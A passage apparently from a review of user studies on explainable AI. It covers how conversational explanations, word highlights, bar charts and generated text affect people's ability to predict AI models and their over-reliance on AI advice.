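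Two controlled studies tested whether conversation helps people use a model well, and neither found a clear benefit. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a poor model to predict hourly bike rentals. All 42 participants saw plots of how each feature affected its predictions. One group could ask a language model with access to the rental model for help with the plots, while the other had a fixed list of written questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without help.

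| Measure | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it fails | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups predicted better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, but they may have relied on common sense about cycling. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but their data are less conclusive than that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error runs from about 10 rentals lower with conversation to about 15 higher. Participants also used the help only modestly, which limits how much difference either kind could make.

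*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how much 306 people relied on an AI's advice when judging ten loan applications. For each application, participants made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, and the other four could also explore SHAP scores, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation.

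The table shows each group's average results. The last two columns cover only cases where a participant's first decision differed from the AI's advice.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with menus | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
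| Chat with menus and reminders of the user's own criteria | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

Every interactive explanation increased over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its advice kept a correct first answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those who used the dashboard and 11% for those who used the language model. The difference between the dashboard and the language model was significant. The menu-based chats didn't differ significantly from the dashboard, so the results don't show that conversation as such increases over-reliance. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), as participants given interactive explanations accepted more of the AI's correct advice but also more of its mistakes.

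He and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. Consistent with this, when participants named the three features that had most influenced their decisions, the language-model group's choices matched the SHAP ranking worst, even though this group spent the longest on the study (62 minutes on average). Fluent replies may have made the advice more convincing without teaching people much about the model.

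The 11% figure is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each participant had at most three chances to resist a mistake. He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, and it used GPT-4, a much older model than those now available.

A dialogue system can answer follow-up questions, which a heat map can't, but it lacks the overview. A heat map of the waiter review shows all seven words at once, including any influence the reader wouldn't have thought to ask about. In a dialogue, a user who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on "waiter" may never find out. The participants Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted both a conversation for specific questions and a dashboard that keeps the general picture in view.

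## Whether highlights help people predict a model

Seeing how much each word influenced a model gives readers little understanding unless it helps them predict what the model will do. Researchers test this property, called simulatability, by comparing people's predictions with and without explanations. In the main experiments on text, highlights helped people while visible, but studying them did not reliably improve predictions about new texts. The clearest lasting benefit came from a list of words that the model associated with each label, but the list helped people change the model's output rather than predict it.

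### Three kinds of test

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two of the tests in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would output for a changed version of the input. In a third test, the person edits an input to change the output.

People can pass the simplest version of forward simulation without understanding the model. In the heat map of the waiter review, "horribly" and "rude" have the colour that marks support for the label "negative", so anyone who knows the colour key can answer "negative" without reading the review. In the study by Feldhus and colleagues, participants who guessed labels from heat maps and generated text could use this kind of clue. A LIME explanation can reveal even more, because it may state the predicted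 probability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified three earlier studies that tested people on the same items for which they had seen explanations. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal showed participants explanations for one set of inputs and asked them to predict the model's output on another. This prevents participants from reading the answer off the explanation, but they have to remember what they learned and apply it to different words.

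People have to remember less in counterfactual simulation because the original input and its explanation stay visible. But the explanation may not include a score for the new word, for example when "slightly" replaces "horribly".

Editing shows whether people know how to influence the model. It also gives a finer measurement, since an edit can lower the model's confidence without changing the label.

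### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The study used two models, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that used tabular records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

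Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five words or table entries with their numerical attribution scores, without a heat map. Anchor gave a rule, for example that a certain output is very likely when a particular word is present. The prototype method showed a similar known example and the features that made it similar. The decision-boundary method listed a series of changes that would reverse the output. The composite explanation combined all four.

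The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants also made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them. The researchers chose inputs for the forward test so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes reversed the model's output.

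The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to accuracy across both tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | 11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Anchor | 1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | 5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
| Prototype | 3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | 1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | 5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) |
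| Composite | 3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | 0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) |

Hase and Bansal found a significant gain only for LIME on income records (p = 0.014). When they instead separated the results by type of test, prototypes improved people's counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Each analysis made ten comparisons, so neither result would meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

LIME may have done better on income records because every record has the same columns. A reader who learns that education matters can apply that to the next record, whereas the next film review may contain none of the words already explained.

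The intervals are wide enough to allow for a useful benefit on film reviews. But participants saw the examples twice and made each prediction twice, and this practice could have raised their scores even without explanations. The small gains may therefore overstate how much the explanations helped.

One film review illustrates when word scores can help. It said that the film "pretty much sucks" but had a funny moment or two. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, and a changed version of the review kept both words but replaced "sucks" with a similar verb phrase. Participants correctly predicted that the label would stay the same in three of six responses before seeing the LIME or prototype explanation, and in five of six afterward.

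The other review described "a bittersweet film". LIME gave five of its words weights smaller than 0.04, while the baseline of its linear approximation was 0.91. Replacing three of those words reversed the label, though nothing in the weights indicated that such small influences could do so. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them predict the model. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, but improved accuracy by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

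### Editing reviews to change the label

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people may learn how some words affect a model's prediction without being able to work out how all the words in a text combine. They asked 173 people to predict and then influence how models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake.

For each review, participants guessed the model's label and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that label. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay. They saw the new confidence after every edit. Each session had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Only the training reviews had highlights, which changed as participants edited.

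One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the highlights showed those weights. The other was based on BERT. Separate groups saw its LIME scores, its integrated gradients scores or the weights of a "student", a simple linear model trained to imitate it. Another group saw the student's highlights and a global list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. Control groups saw no explanations but could still experiment with the models.

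| Model and explanation | Labels predicted correctly | Labels reversed in training | Labels reversed in test | Fall in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
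| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved prediction. For the logistic regression, the highlights came directly from the model's weights, so unfaithful scores can't explain this result. A more likely reason is that people find it hard to remember many weights and add them up. Arora and colleagues mention a study of house-price models in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

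Integrated gradients helped participants reverse BERT's labels while the highlights were visible, but not in the test. LIME did not help in either phase, even though participants paid attention to its highlights. Of the first words they replaced, 67% were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. However, editing the words that LIME highlighted contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence.

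The word list gave the only clear benefit in the test. People who had seen it reversed BERT's label 18.7 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). About one in five of their edits used a word from the list, even after it was removed, so they evidently remembered some of the words. But they predicted BERT's labels no better than the control group. People can manipulate a model if they know a few words that push it towards "genuine", but to predict its label for an unedited review, they must weigh all the words together.

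The evidence for the other lasting benefits is weaker. Arora and colleagues write that the logistic regression's weights had an effect on confidence in the test that was significant at the 5% level, but their table of estimates gives a p-value only below 0.1 and an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points. The effect of the student's highlights without the list was also not statistically significant in the test.

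### Belief bias and the number of model errors

A participant who doesn't know what a model will do can predict the answer that seems right. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically. For example, the premise that no animals can fly implies that neither birds nor cats can fly, but people are more likely to reject the argument about birds.

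In a simulation test, the success of this strategy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose there are two labels, a reader identifies the true one with probability *r*, and the model does so with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent and the reader always predicts the label that seems true, they agree with probability

$$P(\text{agreement}) = ra + (1-r)(1-a)$$

A reader who judges 90% of film reviews correctly, and predicts that a model with 81% accuracy will give the same answers, would be right about the model's output about 75% of the time. If the test contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the same reader would score 50% with the same knowledge of the model.

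The formula also suggests that participants in the hotel-review study learned little about BERT's overall behaviour. People can identify fake reviews in that dataset about 60% of the time, and BERT was right 89.8% of the time. Someone who ignored the model and guessed whether each review was fake would therefore match BERT's label about 58% of the time, close to the control group's 57.1%.

González and colleagues tested belief bias by explaining both a strong model and a deliberately weak one. Each model answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The strong model was right on about 75% of the questions, and the weak model on about 15%. The weak model selected the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage, so it answered a question ending in "first recorded?" with "recorded".

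The 123 participants had to select the words that the model would choose. Some saw only the passage, and others also saw the ten tokens with the highest attribution scores. These scores came from integrated gradients or from plain gradients, which measure the slope only at the real input. After each question, participants saw the model's actual answer. Some versions of the passages had an added sentence designed to mislead the model but not a person. The table shows how often participants selected the model's answer, excluding the first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

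| Model and passage | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, original | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Strong, misleading sentence added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Weak, original | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Weak, misleading sentence added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without highlights, participants who saw the weak model and the original passages gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They did not discover the model's simple rule, even with feedback. Highlights brought their answers much closer to the model's. All the gains in the table are significant except the one for plain gradients with the strong model and misleading sentences. In that condition, participants gave the correct answer 60% of the time, so they still often relied on their own reading.

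The ranking of the two attribution methods also reversed with the weak model. Plain gradients worked better for that model, but a study of only the strong model with original passages would have favoured integrated gradients.

These gains are much larger than Hase and Bansal's, mainly because the highlights stayed visible during the predictions. González and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people can't learn a model's behaviour from a few examples. They limited the highlights to ten tokens to avoid simply marking the answer, but if the answer was among those ten, the participant still had far fewer words to choose from than in the full passage. The experiment therefore shows that highlights help people locate a model's answer, but not whether anyone could have applied the weak model's rule once the highlights were gone.

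In a second experiment, 48 people used highlights from two models to choose the one likely to perform better. When one model was strong and the other weak, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When a medium-quality model replaced the weak one, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, close to chance, but only to 85% with plain gradients. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison described the highlighted words as irrelevant. González and colleagues acknowledge that those words may still have reflected the models' computations more faithfully, in which case an expert might have made better use of them.

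Visible heat maps don't always help people predict a model's answers. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018) tested them on a system that answers questions about images. According to Arora and colleagues, participants could see the heat maps during both training and testing but still did not predict the answers better. Hase and Bansal later criticised the study for explaining the same items it tested, but that flaw should have favoured the heat maps, so it can't explain the lack of benefit. The results may differ from González and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Highlighting part of a passage can reveal an answer taken from it, while highlighting part of a photograph may leave several answers possible.

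### How readers use highlights

Interviews can show how people use a display, which accuracy scores don't measure. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) interviewed 30 people who had judged whether a classifier had assigned biomedical articles to the right topics. Although participants were checking the classifier rather than predicting it, the interviews help explain why highlights may not lead to understanding.

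Each participant judged 12 articles with only the title and abstract, and 12 with the classifier's confidence and optional sentence highlights added. Half of the assigned topics were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 60.0% without the additions and 63.1% with them, not a significant difference. However, on seven-point scales, the additions raised participants' confidence from 3.70 to 5.17 and their ratings of how understandable the predictions were from 3.28 to 5.33. The two additions always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

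Sixteen participants said the highlights influenced how they read the abstracts. They read highlighted sentences first, spent more time on them or read nothing else. Sixteen also used the highlights to learn about unfamiliar subjects. For example, one worked out that "plasma" was a good sign of the topic haematology. Highlights could also reveal the cause of a mistake, such as when a sentence contained words related to the topic but described only future research.

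Others misunderstood the display. Twelve participants thought that a darker sentence contained more words related to the topic, but a single influential word could also make a sentence dark. Two ignored the highlights when the classifier's confidence was low, although the highlighted sentences could still be the most relevant. Ten lost trust in the system after seeing highlights or confidence values that looked wrong.

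The way Qu and colleagues calculated the colours may have added to the difficulty. They applied the classifier to each sentence separately and converted the resulting probability *P* into a colour intensity:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{\max(0,\ P-0.5)}{0.5}$$

A sentence with a probability of 0.80 had an intensity of 0.60, while one with a probability of 0.10 had no colour. The display therefore showed evidence for the assigned topic but never evidence against it. Participants said they disagreed confidently only when they found solid evidence that the article was about something else. In both conditions, they accepted 58% to 59% of the assignments, although only half were correct. Eighteen participants also found the features of little help in borderline cases, which had few highlights. A second colour for opposing evidence might have helped, but the study did not test one.

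### Studies of newer language models

Very few human experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to have tested whether highlights help people predict a current language model's behaviour. Recent studies mostly collect ratings, as Boyle and colleagues did for their customised highlights, or ask about written explanations.

The closest evidence comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used GPT-4's written explanations of its own answers. Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation.

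Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

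Some researchers use models in place of human participants. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained new copies of BERT and BART to imitate the models being explained, and found that highlights of related pairs of phrases were the most useful. Such results are a weak substitute for human tests, since Poché and colleagues found that language models acting as predictors often solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanations.

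Generated text also makes highlights harder to study and to read. A heat map for a classifier needs one score per word because the classifier produces one label, but a language model produces many tokens, and each input token can influence all of them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that displays these influences as an interactive grid. For a 50-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the grid has 5,000 scores. The tool adds a summary generated by another language model, so a test of whether the tool helps people predict the model being explained would have to separate the grid's effect from the summary's.

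## How the format affects decisions and reliance on AI

People who get advice from an AI can usually see its output, so they have to decide whether to accept it rather than predict what it will be. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones.

In most experiments that compared formats, written explanations made people follow the AI more often, while highlights had a smaller effect. People agreed more often with the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so accuracy changed little. Highlights helped most clearly in image inspection, where factory workers and radiologists could check the marked spot themselves.

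### How reliance can rise without accuracy

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One person sees only its answers, and an equally skilled person also sees explanations.

| | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right (out of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Followed the AI in total | 72 | 84 |
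| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The explanations produce six more correct decisions where the AI is right and six more mistakes where it is wrong. Reliance rises by 12 percentage points, but accuracy stays the same. In general,

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

where *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* is how often the person follows it in those cases, and *w* is how often the person follows it when it is wrong. In the example, *r* rises by 7.5 points and *w* by 30 points, and 0.8 × 7.5 equals 0.2 × 30. The more accurate the AI, the more over-reliance an unchanged accuracy can conceal.

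Accuracy can also improve without the person getting better at telling good advice from bad. For example, if *r* and *w* both rise by 10 points, accuracy with this AI rises by 6 points (8 − 2).

### Early experiments with highlighted reviews

In an early study, word heat maps improved people's accuracy mostly because people agreed with the model more often. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a linear model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's label raised the workers' accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a heat map of ten influential words raised it to 72.5%. The map used shades of blue to show the size of each word's weight, but did not show which label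 the word supported.

The model was so much more accurate than the workers that following it more often was almost certain to improve their accuracy. Workers who saw the label and heat map followed it 78.7% of the time. If they had chosen at random which predictions to follow, they would have been right about 71% of the time. Their actual accuracy implies that they followed about 79% of the model's right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

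Lai and Tan also tested heat maps that coloured random words, which significantly increased agreement with the model, to 73.4%. The real heat map had a significantly larger effect, so the choice of words mattered, but colour alone produced some of the effect. With a plain statement that the model was about 87% accurate, 74.6% of decisions were correct, about the same as with the heat map.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI would do better alone in such a task. They listed eight earlier experiments with this problem, including Lai and Tan's, and then designed tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of them, online workers judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 42 of the 50. One display showed the AI's answer and its confidence, and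 others added highlights based on LIME scores. About 100 workers used each display.

Workers judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights also marked the evidence for that answer. Adding highlights to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on either beer or book reviews. When the AI was wrong, highlights lowered accuracy on beer reviews but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, which may have taught workers to be careful. Each set included only eight AI mistakes, so the difference could easily be due to the particular reviews used.

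Confidence was hard to improve on because low confidence was a good warning of mistakes. In each set, seven of the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence were wrong, compared with one of the other 25. Highlights that show only the evidence for the AI's answer don't warn people that it may be wrong.

Highlights can also hide an AI's mistake. For one book review, the AI wrongly predicted "positive" with 62.7% confidence. A reader who saw only the most positive sentence highlighted could stop there and miss the negative ending. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested a display that also highlighted the opposing evidence, in a second colour, whenever the AI's confidence was low. With this display, workers agreed less often with the AI's uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have doubted the predictions that deserved doubt without knowing the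 correct answer.

### Highlights, bars and text compared

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for attribution scores, using tabular data instead of texts. The 283 participants predicted whether students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out, from information such as grades, tuition payments and family background. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. They received no feedback. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students.

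A group of 72 people saw only the AI's suggestion. Another group also saw table entries highlighted in green or red, with stronger colours for larger scores. A third group saw the scores as a bar chart, and a fourth read a text ChatGPT wrote from the scores. The next table compares each explanation format with the suggestion alone. The last column covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

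| Format | Participants | Time on the final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 74 | 1.9 times (1.4 to 2.6) | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bars | 63 | 3.2 times (2.1 to 4.9) | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 74 | 4.0 times (2.7 to 5.9) | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

Bars and text significantly increased switching, but highlights did not. The intervals are very wide, and those for highlights and bars overlap considerably, so the results don't establish that bars are more persuasive than highlights.

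Spillner and colleagues write that people were 4.9 and 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, but these figures are odds ratios. The statistical model's baseline odds of switching are 0.574, a probability of 36%. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 gives a probability of 79%, so at this baseline, people who read the text would be a little over twice as likely to switch.

The odds ratio of 6.5 for text also applies only to people without experience of AI, because the model includes an interaction between text and AI experience, with an odds ratio of 0.28. For people with experience, the odds ratio for text is 6.5 × 0.28, or about 1.8.

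### Who switched to wrong answers

More switching to the AI's answer would be good if people switched mainly when the AI was right. Across all displays, participants who disagreed with the AI switched in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong. This gap was smaller or reversed in some groups.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
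| All displays, no AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| All displays, AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bars, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience found the text almost equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong. People with AI experience who saw bars gave up correct answers more often than they corrected mistakes. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and the AI was wrong about only four students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

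People's final choices were right 72.3% of the time, up from 65.5% for their first choices and close to the AI's own accuracy of 73%. Most of the groups that switched more often also accepted more wrong suggestions. Spillner and colleagues did not report whether final accuracy differed between formats.

### Did participants read the explanations?

Longer times suggest that people paid more attention to bars and text, but text also takes longer to read than a few coloured cells. The published example has about 270 words, which most people would need about a minute to read. Four times the model's baseline of 4 seconds is only 16 seconds, so many participants probably skimmed.

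The result of a hidden attention test is consistent with this. In the second round of the study, one explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention question, 87% did not follow the instruction. Spillner and colleagues first thought this meant participants weren't taking the task seriously. However, participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than the others.

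The test used the easiest of the 15 students. Everyone who saw this student made the correct first choice and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Across the whole study, participants spent 54% as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The failed test therefore shows that people skip explanations that seem unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they ignored explanations when the AI disagreed with them.

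Readers who skim an explanation may miss the one fact that should make them object. The last paragraph of the example text says that being male lowered the student's predicted chance of graduating, and attributes this to "societal and behavioral factors". Someone who read only the opening, about passed exams and paid fees, would not learn that the AI had used the student's gender.

### Different AI systems behind the formats

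A more serious weakness in the comparison between formats is that the two rounds used different AI systems. The first round tested highlights and the display without an explanation, and the second tested bars and text.

In the first round, Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's suggestion for each student in advance, without a trained model, then calculated how well each table entry fitted that suggestion. In the second round, they trained a simple classifier, limiting its data to keep accuracy at the same level, and calculated SHAP scores for it. Systems with equal accuracy can make different mistakes and produce different explanations, so people may have switched more often in the second round because its suggestions or scores were more convincing, whatever the format.

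The second round also excluded people who failed the ordinary attention question, which the researchers had not used in the first. The only comparison within the first round is between highlights and no explanation, and it showed no significant effect on switching. Bars and text were tested in the same round, so they can also be compared fairly, but their estimates are close and their intervals overlap almost completely.

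### Narratives without attribution scores

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that written explanations increase reliance. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative.

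GPT-4o wrote these narratives from the facts of each case, not from attribution scores, giving a prediction followed by its reasons. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to fluent reasons for an answer, not how well they understand attribution scores put into words.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), but reliance did (p = 0.03). Participants followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral narratives than with predictions alone. Reliance was lower with the extremely persuasive narratives than with the milder ones, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. These narratives also slowed decisions, even though the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

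Further analysis showed that narratives increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, so they did not make people more selective about which predictions to accept. If both agreement rates rose by 5 percentage points and the AI was right 70% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by only 2 points (3.5 − 1.5). With 80 people per type of display, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

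### Highlights and written reasons in tutoring

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested highlights and written reasons on the same people with the same AI. Their 95 participants, 47 of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise. By the study's standard, effective praise is specific and mentions effort rather than ability. GPT-4 labelled each reply, wrote a reason for its label and highlighted the parts of the reply that met the standard. As with the narratives, neither format used attribution scores.

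Each participant judged 20 replies with each of five displays. GPT-4 was right about 16 of every 20. The table combines the averages for tutors and other participants, and the times exclude extreme values.

| Display | Correct decisions | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 24% | 6.9 |
| Label | 72% | 71% | 17% | 6.4 |
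| Label and highlights | 73% | 72% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Label and reason | 74% | 77% | 14% | 11.1 |
| Label, highlights and reason | 75% | 78% | 12% | 12.0 |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance (both p = 0.004). Highlights did not significantly affect either, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Both kinds nearly doubled the time per reply, so people evidently looked at the highlights even though their decisions changed little.

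Without any help, participants already misjudged 53% of the replies that GPT-4 got wrong, so many of the mistakes counted as over-reliance in the lower rows would have happened anyway. Showing the label raised the figure to 71%, and adding written reasons raised it by about six more points.

Tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the other participants but also rejected more correct ones, and they were less accurate overall (71.2% against 74.7%). In the student-dropout study, people with AI experience were also more reluctant to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. General scepticism reduces over-reliance, but it lowers accuracy when the AI is usually better than the person.

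### Heat maps, text and probabilities for visual puzzles

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a heat map with generated text and with the AI's probabilities. Each of 100 university students solved ten puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten. The heat map showed which parts of the images changed the AI's output most when covered up.

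| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% |
| Prediction | 53.5% |
| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% |
| Prediction and generated text | 57.0% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 60.5% |

The prediction produced nearly all of the improvement. None of the three additions led to a significant further gain, and all the averages were close to the AI's accuracy of 60%.

Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which is how often people chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four AI mistakes. The rate was 16.2% with generated text (13 of 80 decisions) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each display and used different models for the predictions shown with text and those shown with probabilities, so some of the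 gap may reflect easier puzzles or more obvious mistakes.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle first without help, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heat map or generated text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed with the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The explanations therefore raised confidence but not accuracy, much as generated text raised perceived trust in the study by Truss and colleagues.

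### When highlights make checking easier

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. They varied both in a task where a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze, and found situations in which explanations reduced over-reliance. Mazes suit the argument because tracing a drawn route is much quicker than finding one.

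By the same reasoning, highlights should help when they lead the reader to something that is quick to check and settles the question. For example, a worker inspecting a circuit board can easily see that a component is missing once a highlight shows where to look.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, studied this kind of task at a Siemens factory. Workers inspected 200 images of electronic products, each shown next to an image of a faultless product. Everyone saw the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of possible defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without a heat map.

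The table below uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and on images without one. This measure keeps people from scoring well by approving everything when defects are rare.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
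| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and neither group needed significantly more time. Factory workers with heat maps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

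The radiologists improved differently, following more of the AI's correct predictions but overruling somewhat fewer of its wrong ones. They detected 90.4% of lesions both with and without heat maps, and the gain came from fewer false alarms. A likely reason for the difference is that radiologists have no lesion-free image of the same patient for comparison. The heat map shows where to look, but deciding whether a shadow is a lesion remains difficult.

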